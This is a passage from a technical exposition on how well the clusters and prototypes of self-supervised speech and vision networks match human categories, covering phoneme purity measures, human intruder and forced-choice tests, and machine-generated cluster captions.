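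A phoneme can include several physically different sounds. The "p" in "pat" comes with a puff of air that the "p" in "spat" lacks, yet English speakers hear both as "p". Phoneticians call such variants allophones of one phoneme, and use "phone" for a speech sound regardless of its role in distinguishing words. A network that grouped sounds purely by acoustics might separate the two "p" sounds.

### Labelling every frame

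Speech encoders commonly produce one vector for each 20-millisecond frame of sound. Researchers usually label each frame with a phoneme by forced alignment, in which a program uses a recording's transcript to find the phoneme boundaries that best fit the sound.

The resulting labels contain errors. Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoPhon*, warn that automatic transcriptions follow canonical pronunciations, so a sound the speaker dropped may still get a label. Some frames also span a boundary between phones. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) used TIMIT, a collection of American English sentences with marked phone boundaries, and found that only 70.9 percent of 40-millisecond windows had a single phone filling at least 80 percent of their length. Shorter frames are less likely to span a boundary, but some mismatch is unavoidable.

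Even the length of the list depends on convention. DiscoPhon uses 39 phonemes for English, while the probing study kept 57 phone classes.

### How HuBERT makes its clusters

HuBERT is a self-supervised speech network that learns by predicting cluster numbers. To make the clusters, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) took 960 hours of English audiobooks and described each short frame of sound by 39 numbers called MFCCs. Thirteen of these summarise the frame's spectrum, and the rest describe how the spectrum is changing. K-means then sorted the frames into 100 clusters. The network received the recordings with spans of ten frames hidden, and learned to predict each hidden frame's cluster number from the surrounding speech.

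For the second round, Hsu and colleagues ran k-means again, on vectors from the sixth of the trained network's 12 transformer layers. The resulting 500 clusters became the targets for further training. The targets for larger versions of HuBERT came from the ninth layer of the second-round network.

HuBERT's approach draws on DeepCluster, but its targets stay fixed for a whole round of training instead of changing with every pass through the data. HuBERT also learns a vector for each cluster number and predicts by comparing its output with these vectors, so they are prototypes too. The phoneme measurements below are for the k-means clusters.

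A network can learn good features by predicting crude acoustic clusters, but hiding the frames it predicts is essential. After fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech, a network trained to predict only hidden frames had a word error rate of about 18 percent, compared with 96 percent for one trained to predict only visible frames. The network has to learn which sounds tend to follow which to predict a hidden frame's cluster, whereas it can predict a visible frame's cluster by imitating the clustering.

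### Three measures on one table

Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the share of all frames that have phoneme *i* and fall in cluster *j*. Hsu and colleagues' three measures then reduce to

$$\text{phone purity}=\sum_j \max_i p(i,j),\qquad \text{cluster purity}=\sum_i \max_j p(i,j),$$

$$\text{PNMI}=\frac{I(y;z)}{H(y)}=1-\frac{H(y\mid z)}{H(y)},$$

where *y* is a frame's phoneme and *z* its cluster. Phone purity is the majority purity of the clusters, averaged over frames. Cluster purity, despite its name, is a form of coverage: it takes the cluster that holds the most frames of each phoneme and averages the share it holds. PNMI, or phone-normalised mutual information, is the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears when one knows the cluster.

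Suppose a recording has 100 frames: 50 of the vowel /a/, 30 of /s/ and 20 of /t/. One clustering has two clusters, A and B. Another splits A into two and B into three.

| Phoneme | A | B | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/ | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| /s/ | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| /t/ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

With two clusters, the largest entries in the columns are 50 and 30, so phone purity is 0.80. Every phoneme falls entirely within one cluster, so cluster purity is 1. The uncertainty about the phoneme is initially 1.03 nats. Knowing the cluster reduces it to zero in A and 0.67 nats in B, or 0.34 nats on average, so PNMI is 0.67.

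With five clusters, the largest column entries are 25, 25, 27, 7 and 10, so phone purity rises to 0.94. The largest row entries are 25, 27 and 10, so cluster purity falls to 0.62. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.16 nats, and PNMI rises to 0.85.

Splitting a cluster never lowers phone purity or PNMI, and never raises cluster purity. Phone purity can't fall because the largest phoneme counts in the parts add up to at least the largest count in the original cluster. Cluster purity can't rise because splitting can't increase the largest share of a phoneme that falls in a single cluster. PNMI can't fall because the finer cluster number still determines the coarser one.

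### What the measures show

Running k-means with more clusters doesn't produce exact subdivisions of the old ones, but real results follow the same pattern. In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) grouped the vectors of Data2Vec-AQC, a self-supervised network for Indian languages, into between 500 and 10,000 clusters. The table gives their results for Bengali beside those of Hsu and colleagues for raw acoustic features.

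| Vectors | Clusters | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, English | 100 | 0.335 | 0.099 | 0.255 |
| MFCCs, English | 500 | 0.356 | 0.031 | 0.287 |
| Data2Vec-AQC, Bengali | 500 | 0.336 | 0.123 | 0.22 |
| Data2Vec-AQC, Bengali | 2,000 | 0.431 | 0.070 | 0.37 |
| Data2Vec-AQC, Bengali | 10,000 | 0.539 | 0.049 | 0.51 |

With 10,000 clusters, labelling each cluster with its most common phoneme gives the correct phoneme for 54 percent of the Bengali frames. But the cluster that holds the most frames of a given phoneme contains, on average, only about 5 percent of that phoneme's frames. Kothari and colleagues describe the larger clusterings as moving towards "phoneme aligned units", a description that fits the 54 percent figure much better than the 5 percent figure.

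The extra clusters carry usable information. Kothari and colleagues turned Bengali clusters back into speech and ran a speech recogniser on the output. Its word error rate fell from 60 percent with 500 clusters to 25 percent with 10,000.

The choice of layer and training round matters even more than the number of clusters. Clustering HuBERT's sixth layer after the first round gave a PNMI of 0.575 with 100 clusters and 0.686 with 500, compared with 0.253 and 0.287 for MFCCs. Hsu and colleagues also compared the rounds in a separate analysis, where values were somewhat lower throughout. With 500 clusters each, PNMI in that analysis was 0.276 for MFCCs, 0.637 for layer 6 after the first round and 0.704 for layer 9 after the second. Labels from a supervised alignment system, with 8,976 units, reached 0.809.

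The first-round network's best features were around layer 6, and quality dropped sharply in the last few layers. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these layers were learning to reproduce the crude MFCC clusters. In the second-round network, which had better targets, quality generally improved towards the last layers. Its best layer beat the first round's best on phone purity and PNMI but was slightly worse on cluster purity, so which network looks better can depend on the measure, even with the number of clusters held fixed. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) found that phone purity usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers of HuBERT-style networks. The claim that "HuBERT's clusters match phonemes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the round, the layer and the number of clusters.

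### Phonemes, or something finer

If the best cluster for a phoneme holds only a small part of it, one possible reason is that different clusters represent different stages of the sound. To say "t", a speaker first closes off the air and then releases it. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, found that HuBERT tends to represent such consonants as a sequence of clusters, which speech researchers call units, with distinct units for closure and release. They conclude that the units correspond to "sub-phonetic events".

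Neighbouring sounds are another candidate. In *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, Sicherman and Adi (2023) rebuilt recordings from a lookup table that held one snippet of real speech per unit, then ran a speech recogniser on the rebuilt audio. With 100 HuBERT units, the character error rate was 57 percent. When they also used the units before and after to choose each snippet, the rate fell to 6 percent, close to the 4 percent for a neural speech synthesiser. Less than 1 percent of the time, the table had no matching entry and they took the snippet from the original recording.

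Sicherman and Adi infer that different units represent the same phoneme in different contexts, which would explain why many units seem redundant. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because snippets recorded between matching neighbours also join more smoothly, and that could help the recogniser regardless of what the units encode.

They also tested whether the units reflect the speaker. With 200 HuBERT units, V-measure agreement (scaled to 100) was 46.6 for phonemes, 2.0 for speakers and 0.2 for gender. The MFCC clusters agreed more with speakers (13.8) than with phonemes (9.0). Unlike PNMI, the V-measure penalises fragmentation. Increasing the number of HuBERT units from 200 to 2,000 lowered the phoneme score to 43.3 and raised the speaker score to 5.2.

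Although single units scored low on speaker identity, sequences of them still carried information about it. A small network that read whole sequences of the 200 units identified the speaker 65 percent of the time.

Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, noted that earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. Some found that the learned units correspond to sub-phonetic events, while others found that they correspond strongly to phonemes. For each of 40 phonetic categories, they measured how often each unit occurs. In wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised speech network, these distributions had an average entropy of 3.97 bits, the same as if each category used about 16 units equally often.

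No category had an entropy of zero, which they take to confirm that no phoneme corresponds to just one unit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because wav2vec 2.0 draws its units from two codebooks and the analysis pooled them. If every frame contributes one unit from each codebook, the entropy can't fall below 1 bit, even with a perfect match. But the measured average is far above 1 bit.

The spread also makes phonetic sense. Vowels, which vary more with context and accent, had higher entropy than consonants (4.28 against 3.78 bits), and similar sounds had similar distributions. Differences between the distributions correlated at 0.63 with a standard measure of phonetic distance. /h/ was grouped with consonants such as /p/ and /t/, probably because the puff of air after these resembles an /h/. One would expect this if the units stood for pieces of sound that several phonemes share,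 but not if they stood for phonemes.

Comparisons with human listeners also give reason to doubt that the units are phonemes. Languages divide sounds into phonemes differently, so a network that had learned English phonemes should treat sounds roughly as English speakers do. *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (2022) compared networks with French- and English-speaking listeners and found that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT seemed to develop a perceptual space that wasn't specific to either language. Networks trained with phone labels were better at predicting the effects of a listener's native language.

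### Recent work on speech units

Newer studies make it easier to see the difference between clusters that carry information about phonemes and clusters that match them one to one. Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, plotted phonemes against clusters from WavLM, a relative of HuBERT, and found a clear diagonal. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a diagonal appears only after someone sorts the columns, and the evidence is how dark it is compared with the rest of the plot. The plots show clusters specialising in particular phonemes, with related vowels sharing some clusters. But a single phoneme can take up a long stretch of the diagonal, which means it is spread across many clusters.

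DiscoPhon tests the stronger claim directly, in twelve languages. One track allows 256 units and assigns each to the phoneme it most often accompanies, so several units can share a phoneme. The other allows only as many units as there are phonemes, plus one for silence, and assigns exactly one to each phoneme. After further training on ten hours of unlabelled speech in each language, the best networks reached a PNMI of about 0.64 on the test languages in the first track. In the second, every network had a phone error rate above 100 percent, which is possible because the rate counts extra phonemes as well as wrong and missing ones.

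Poli and colleagues blame the one-to-one rule rather than the smaller number of units. Common sounds such as /a/ take up several units, and when each sound may have only one, the leftover units go to phonemes they match badly. This explanation is plausible, but the two tracks differ in both the rule and the number of units, so comparing them can't show which is responsible.

Even with 256 units, the lowest average error rate on the test languages was 62 percent. Most errors were insertions, in which the units switched back and forth within a single phoneme. PNMI scores each frame separately, so it doesn't directly penalise this switching.

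Results also depend on whether the units are a network's own or come from k-means. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at 256 units. SpidR's learned units had a lower PNMI than k-means units from the same layer (0.602 against 0.636), while those of its predecessor, DinoSR, had a higher one (0.620 against 0.558). As with SeLa and SCAN on images, k-means can overstate or understate how well a network's own prototypes match human categories.

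A higher PNMI also does not guarantee more useful units. A language model trained on SpidR's units distinguished real words from invented ones 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for one trained on HuBERT's units, which had the higher PNMI. However, Poli and colleagues found that unit quality predicted such scores well across many models and layers.

The latest systems use several sets of clusters instead of one. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) learns separate prototypes at several layers and gives a language model six streams of units at once. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story rose from 74.7 percent with one stream to 78.9 percent with six, and giving the single-stream model equal computation closed little of the gap.

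### What carries over to images

A PNMI of 0.7 is possible even if every phoneme is scattered over a dozen clusters. Similarly, in image networks, a high mutual information score for a whole clustering doesn't show that prototype 17 means "zebra". The clusters may separate zebras from everything else while each one captures a pose, a background or part of the animal. Such a score only supports a claim about a group of prototypes.

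The measures transfer less well to images. Each frame of speech has one phoneme, whereas a photograph can show a zebra, grass and a tourist at once, and no list covers everything a person might recognise in it. PNMI measures the share of uncertainty about the labels that knowing the cluster removes, so on images it covers only the labels someone collected.

Phonemes also leave out some of what matters in speech. In Mandarin and Yorùbá, a syllable's pitch, or tone, can change which word it is. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) reports that speech units encode tone less reliably than consonants and vowels. DiscoPhon's phoneme list for Mandarin has no tones, so a network that split a vowel by tone would lose cluster purity, just as if it had split the vowel at random.

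## Testing whether people can learn and name a prototype

When images have no labels, a researcher can show people some images from a cluster and see whether they can pick out others that belong to it. This tests the coherence claim. To test the description claim, the researcher can give people a phrase instead of the example images.

### Finding the intruder

The method resembles an earlier test of topic models, which are programs that find themes in large collections of documents. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested the common assumption that people find these topics meaningful. They mixed a topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people which word didn't belong. If the words are dog, cat, horse, pig, cow and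 apple, nearly everyone picks "apple". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and they will be right about one time in six.

Eight people answered each question. For one topic from newspaper articles, seven of the eight picked "taxis" as the intruder, though it was one of the topic's own words, along with "committee", "legislation" and "republican". Chang and colleagues also found that topic models that predicted unseen documents better often had topics that made less sense to people.

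*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that the main alternative to an intrusion test is to ask people to rate each topic, usually on a three-point scale. Ratings have no right answer, so they can't show when someone has imagined a theme, whereas in an intrusion test that person will often pick the wrong word.

Researchers still use intrusion tests, though *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) names the cost of human answers as one of the main obstacles. The test also works for clusters of longer texts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) grouped summaries of conversations with chatbots, then showed people five random summaries from one group and one from another. They found the intruder 93 to 98 percent of the time.

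### Choosing between two images

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) developed a version of this test for image clusters in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. A participant sees ten random images from a cluster and chooses which of two new images fits them better. Only one of the new images comes from the same cluster.

Coherence is the accuracy of these choices. For describability, a short description replaces the ten examples, and the two new images stay the same:

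$$\text{coherence}=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{ten examples}),\qquad \text{describability}=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{description}).$$

Guessing gives 50 percent on either measure. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of *C* means they know a fraction 2*C* − 1 of the answers. A coherence of 72 percent then means they know about 44 percent of them.

The examples and the new member are random draws from the cluster, so the test covers its weaker members as well as the images a gallery would show.

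Scores from this test and from intrusion tests are not comparable. Suppose 80 percent of a cluster's images show zebras, the rest show unrelated things, and everyone recognises the theme. In the two-image test, people choose correctly when the new member is a zebra, which is 80 percent of the time, and guess when it isn't, so they score 90 percent. In an intrusion test with five random members, two thirds of the questions contain at least one member that isn't a zebra. People then have to guess which misfit is the intruder, so they score only about 61 percent overall.

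### Coherent clusters that match no label

Laina and colleagues tested two networks, SeLa and MoCo, on ImageNet. They used SeLa's own 3,000 clusters. MoCo doesn't produce clusters, so they ran k-means with 3,000 centres. They divided the clusters into seven bands by entropy purity, which is 1 when all images in a cluster share one ImageNet label, and drew ten clusters from each band. Each cluster had 20 questions, and three people answered each question.

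The table gives the results for SeLa. The second column shows purity as an equivalent number of labels. For example, a cluster with a purity of 0.5 is as mixed as one divided equally among 32 labels.

| Entropy purity | Equivalent number of equal labels | Coherence, random alternative (%) | Coherence, alternative from the most similar cluster (%) | Describability, human description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
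| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 95.8 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2–4 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.0 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 1 | 99.0 | – | 95.6 |

When the alternatives were chosen at random, people did about as well on SeLa's purest clusters as on 20 ImageNet categories, such as "zebra". More surprisingly, they were right 94 percent of the time on clusters as mixed as an even split among 32 to 63 labels. A researcher who relied on purity would probably have dismissed these clusters as incoherent.

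One SeLa cluster of moderate purity consists of pictures of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, so the pictures are labeled by the objects around them, most often "bassinet". This makes the cluster look mixed, although its theme is clear.

As with the French horn clusters, labels can hide a difference that people easily see. SeLa has one cluster for beach volleyball and another for indoor volleyball, but ImageNet has only the label "volleyball". SeLa also has one cluster for snow leopard portraits and another for full-body views.

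The two networks' clusters also resemble each other more than they resemble ImageNet's categories. Adjusted mutual information was 44.0 between SeLa and MoCo, 40.7 between SeLa and ImageNet, and 37.3 between MoCo and ImageNet. Both networks tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings and activity rather than by breed. This suggests that some of the mismatch with the labels comes from regularities in the photographs that different training methods pick up, not from random errors.

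A cluster can have high coherence and still contain more than one theme. Suppose a cluster is half zebras and half pedestrian crossings. Ten random examples will nearly always include both, so people choosing between a crossing and a teapot will pick the crossing, but they will have learned the cluster as two concepts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of directions in DINOv2 and CLIP, has a separate category, "polysemantic", for directions whose images fall into several distinct groups. The coherence test could easily include a question asking participants how many themes they saw.

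The networks differ most in the lowest band, where SeLa's clusters scored 71.8 percent and MoCo's scored 89.8. Laina and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of about four points either way for SeLa, the width expected from 600 independent answers. But the answers cover only ten clusters, so a different ten might well give an average outside that interval.

### Alternatives from the most similar cluster

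A random alternative makes the question easy. If the examples show zebras, the other image will probably show something unrelated, such as a teapot, and people can answer without knowing exactly which images belong to the cluster. Laina and colleagues therefore repeated the test with alternatives from the most similar cluster, the one whose average feature vector was closest. Accuracy fell to 55–72 percent for SeLa and 57–75 percent for MoCo.

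Even for the purest SeLa clusters, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 72.2 percent. People may have understood these clusters and still chosen wrongly, because with 3,000 clusters for 1,000 categories, the most similar cluster often shows the same thing. If two clusters both contain only zebras, people can't tell which one a new zebra belongs to, even though each has an obvious theme. Laina and colleagues warn that accuracy with these harder alternatives is not by itself a good measure of a cluster's coherence.

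The two scores are more informative together. A cluster that scores 99 percent with random alternatives and 55 percent with similar ones has a theme but shares it with a neighbour. People can recognise what its images have in common, but calling it "the network's zebra prototype" would be wrong because another prototype has the same theme. A cluster that scores high on both has a theme that people can distinguish from its neighbour's, as with the two kinds of volleyball.

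The average accuracy stayed above 50 percent in every band, so people noticed some of the finer differences. A low score could mean either that the network split the images arbitrarily or that it split them by something people overlook. Checking what the neighbouring cluster contains helps to interpret the score. Confusing one zebra cluster with another suggests that the network split a single concept, while confusing it with a cluster of horses would suggest that the examples didn't convey "zebra".

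In topic modeling, intrusion tests measure only whether each topic makes sense by itself, so *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* introduces a task that measures how distinct topics seem to people.

### Replacing the examples with a description

To test describability, Laina and colleagues wrote a name or short description for each cluster. They let each participant answer only one question per cluster per day, so that nobody could learn the cluster from the answers. Describability was usually a little lower than coherence, as one would expect if some themes are easier to see than to put into words.

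In SeLa's lowest band, people scored higher with descriptions (84.2 percent) than with examples (71.8 percent). MoCo's lowest band showed the usual order, with 78.3 percent for descriptions and 89.8 percent for examples. Many of the SeLa clusters in this band consist of blurry or grainy photographs. Someone who sees ten such pictures looks for a common object and finds none, but someone who reads "low quality photo" knows what to look for. A low coherence score can therefore mean that people missed a theme they would have recognised if someone had pointed it out.

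For ImageNet's categories, people were 99.0 percent accurate when given examples but 95.6 percent accurate when given the official names. The 20 names included "admiral", which in ImageNet is a butterfly. The drop may be partly due to people not knowing what a name referred to, rather than to the images.

Vague descriptions can also score well on describability when the alternatives are random. If 40 percent of the images in a collection show animals, the description "animal" is enough to answer 60 percent of the questions about a zebra cluster, and guessing on the rest brings the score to 80 percent. Testing whether "zebra" is the right description therefore requires look-alikes as alternatives. The same applies to machine-written captions.

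### A shortcut in forced choice

Researchers have used similar two-image tests on single units of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. People chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly, and were right 92 percent of the time. Without examples, they were close to chance.

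*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied this test to 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy was about 80 percent for all nine, and people did no better on newer or larger networks than on one from 2014. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Units that people understood well in the easy version often lost that advantage in the harder one.

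Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more basic problem. They repeated the test on two of these networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images should carry almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

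Because the weakly activating examples were still on the screen, people could answer by elimination. If all of those examples show corn and one of the two new images does too, a person can pick the other image without knowing what the unit detects. That answer counts as correct but isn't evidence that the person can recognise the unit's concept.

The size of the shortcut also differs between networks. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead by 27 points to 23. This reversal depends on the method of correction. If people first try to recognise the concept and use elimination only when that fails, the appropriate correction is to divide the gain by the room left above the baseline. The networks then tie at 57 percent, with ResNet-50 gaining 23 out of 40 points and ViT-B/32 about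 26 out of 46. Under either correction, a three-point difference in raw accuracy is weak evidence of which network is easier to understand.

The test Laina and colleagues used for clusters is less prone to this flaw, because it shows people members of the cluster and no counterexamples. But people can still choose by overall resemblance. If the ten examples show zebras on grassland, someone who picks the greener picture will often be right.

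### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced forced choice with two other tasks. In both, people study what the researchers call a feature of the network. They see nine images that activate it strongly, a heatmap for each showing where it is active, and a synthetic image generated to activate it. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image, or write a short description of it and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

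They call the score for clicking localizability. It compares the feature's activity at the clicked point with its activity elsewhere in the same image. Let *p* be the share of the image with lower activity than the clicked point, and *m* the share with activity below the image's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2m} & \text{if } p<m,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-m}{2(1-m)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

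A click on a point of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1. For a feature confined to a small area, 80 percent of the image might have below-average activity, so *m* = 0.8. A click at *p* = 0.9 then scores 0.75. The same *p* would score 0.9 for a feature spread over half of the image.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicking has an expected score of 0.75 − *m*/2, which is 0.35 in the first example and 0.5 in the second. The scale therefore slightly disadvantages networks with compact features. This can't explain the main result, because the networks with more compact features scored higher.

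The descriptions have two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a person's description and small crops from the nine example images. Chance is about 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives results for six vision transformers, with localizability as a percentage.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
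|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. They felt they had recognised a feature, but they pointed to the wrong places and described the same feature differently. This matters to anyone who names clusters by looking at galleries, because their only evidence for a name is the feeling of having recognised something.

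The strongest predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were on small areas of the image. Colin and colleagues suggest that people have to guess what the active areas of a diffuse feature share, whereas a compact feature gives them something definite to look at. Such correlations are tentative because they are based on only six networks.

ViT-B's lead over the self-supervised networks is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, DINOv2 was still well behind ViT-B (65 percent compared with 74), but DINOv3 rose to within 1.4 points of ViT-B and overtook ViT-S. They had also selected the features that mattered most for assigning images to ImageNet's categories, which may favour networks trained on category labels.

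Plausibility is a weaker test than describability because it checks a description only against the images used to write it. It can't show whether the description would help someone else recognise new cases.

### Features from autoencoders and learned prototypes

The features in this study were directions that sparse autoencoders found in each network's patch vectors, not the prototypes that DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned in training. So the scores don't show what share of those prototypes people would understand. A network's prototypes could be easier or harder to understand than its autoencoder directions.

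The autoencoders in this study combined up to 38 directions for each patch, so a direction can represent a single aspect of the patch, whereas a patch prototype has to match the whole patch.

The set of directions also depends partly on chance. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start and checked whether each direction in the first had a similar one in the second. They found a match for 84 percent of DINOv2's directions but only 51 percent of DINOv3's. Restricting the analysis to the recurring directions changed no network's localizability by more than about three points, so the comparison between networks is fairly stable even though individual features vary between runs.

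Both tasks would work for patch prototypes, with the usual similarity map as the heatmap. Whole-image prototypes have no location in the picture, so the clicking task doesn't suit them and the two-image test is the natural choice.

### Designing a test

The choice of image pairs determines what a test can show. For the zebra prototype, they might include the following:

| Image in the cluster | Image outside it | What a wrong choice would suggest |
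|---|---|---|
| Random member | Random image | People can't learn what the cluster has in common |
| Random member | Image from the most similar cluster | The clusters share a theme, or differ in something people overlook |
| Zebra in a concrete zoo yard | Tiger in long grass | People took the theme to be the setting |
| Striped deckchair | Zebra that the network put elsewhere | The network groups by stripes, but people group by animal |

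Random draws will contain few pairs like the last two, so the researcher has to look for them and report them separately. Including them in the average would make the score depend on how many such pairs the researcher found.

A control group that answers the same questions without seeing any examples shows how much of the score comes from general habits. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two versions of an image, each with a patch covering a different place, and asked which would activate a unit more. People were right 60 percent of the time without examples and 66 to 68 percent with them. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63 percent. The examples added at most eight points, but without the control group, 68 percent might have looked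 like a fair understanding of the units.

The clicking task needs this control too, because people who know nothing about a feature will probably click on the main object, where many features are active. For clusters of blurry photographs, the baseline could be below 50 percent if people prefer the sharper picture.

The number of examples also affects the score. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, people scored 73 percent after seeing one strongly activating photograph and 91 percent after seeing nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Researchers who report a coherence score should therefore state how many examples people saw.

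Participants don't seem to need a technical background. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 people who knew convolutional networks and 13 who didn't, though a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. In the 2021 experiment with covered patches, the two lead researchers did only 1 to 6 points better than crowd workers. But knowledge of the subject matter can affect both coherence and naming, so researchers have to say whose concept the prototype is supposed to match.

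It is better to recruit participants who didn't build the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* recruited 16 students with no expertise in interpreting networks to reduce bias. With crowd workers, inattention is also a problem. Of the more than 130,000 answers that Zimmermann and colleagues collected in 2023, only about 76,000 passed all their quality checks, which included questions with obvious answers and limits on how fast people could finish. Researchers should set the rules for excluding people before anyone sees the results.

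Agreement between participants helps explain a low score. Laina and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If each question is either obvious to everyone or a pure guess, alpha should equal 2*C* − 1, where *C* is the accuracy. In MoCo's lowest band, both are 0.80. In SeLa's lowest band, alpha is 0.33 while 2*C* − 1 is 0.44, which suggests that some questions were clear to some people but not to others.

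An alpha well above 2*C* − 1 would mean that people agreed on wrong answers because they had learned a definite concept from the examples, but not the one that the cluster follows, as with "taxis". This is a more serious problem for a claim about meaning than guessing, because a gallery of the same images would mislead nearly everyone in the same way.

Tests often have too few questions to support a claim about a single prototype. Suppose people answer 17 of 20 questions correctly, or 85 percent. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Laina and colleagues use, gives a 95 percent interval from about 62 to 97 percent. If the true accuracy were 62 percent, people would score 17 or higher only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 97 percent, they would score 17 or lower equally rarely. The result rules out guessing, but the cluster could still be anything from muddled to excellent.

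If people answer all 20 questions correctly, the lower confidence limit on their accuracy is still only 83 percent. Raising that limit to 95 percent would require 72 questions answered without a mistake. Having three people answer each of the 20 questions gives 60 answers, but these provide less information than answers to 60 different questions would, because all three people see the same images.

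When researchers test many prototypes, some may score well by luck. If they test 100 clusters that have no theme, with 20 questions each, about two will score 75 percent or more. Any cluster singled out for its high score therefore needs a second test with new images.

When estimating a network's average score, testing more prototypes usually helps more than asking more questions about each one. In a pilot study with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that the average depended more on how many neurons they tested than on how many times they repeated the test for each neuron. Their main experiment therefore covered between 545 and 1,305 features per network, mostly with very few clicks for each. This is enough data to compare networks, but too little to tell whether people understand any particular feature.

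## Describing prototypes by machine

A network can have thousands of distinct prototypes, too many to name by hand, so researchers use programs to describe them. Most of these programs return a description for any prototype, even one with no theme. The description is therefore only a guess at the prototype's meaning, and it needs testing on images the program hasn't seen.

### Choosing one caption for a cluster

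Laina and colleagues tried this in their 2020 study of coherence and describability. They ran an ordinary captioning model on every image, which gave each cluster *c* a set of captions *S*<sub>c</sub>. They then chose the caption that was close to the cluster's other captions and far from the captions of all other clusters:

$$D_c=\arg\min_{s\in S_c}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{s^+\in S_c,\;s^+\neq s} d(s,s^+)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{s^-\notin S_c} d(s,s^-)\Big).$$

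To measure the distance *d*, a language model turns each caption into a vector, and *d* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. Captions with similar meanings are therefore close together even if they share few words. With invented numbers, three captions from a zebra cluster might compare like this:

| Caption | Average distance to the cluster's captions | Average distance to other captions | Difference |
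|---|---|---|---|
| "an animal outdoors" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| "zebras grazing in a field" | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| "a zebra next to a red jeep" | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.40 |

The program picks "zebras grazing in a field". The broader caption resembles too many captions in other clusters, and the one about the jeep fits only one photograph.

The program always writes its caption for a single image. If a cluster is half zebras and half pedestrian crossings, the caption will usually describe only one half.

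### Matching scores with words

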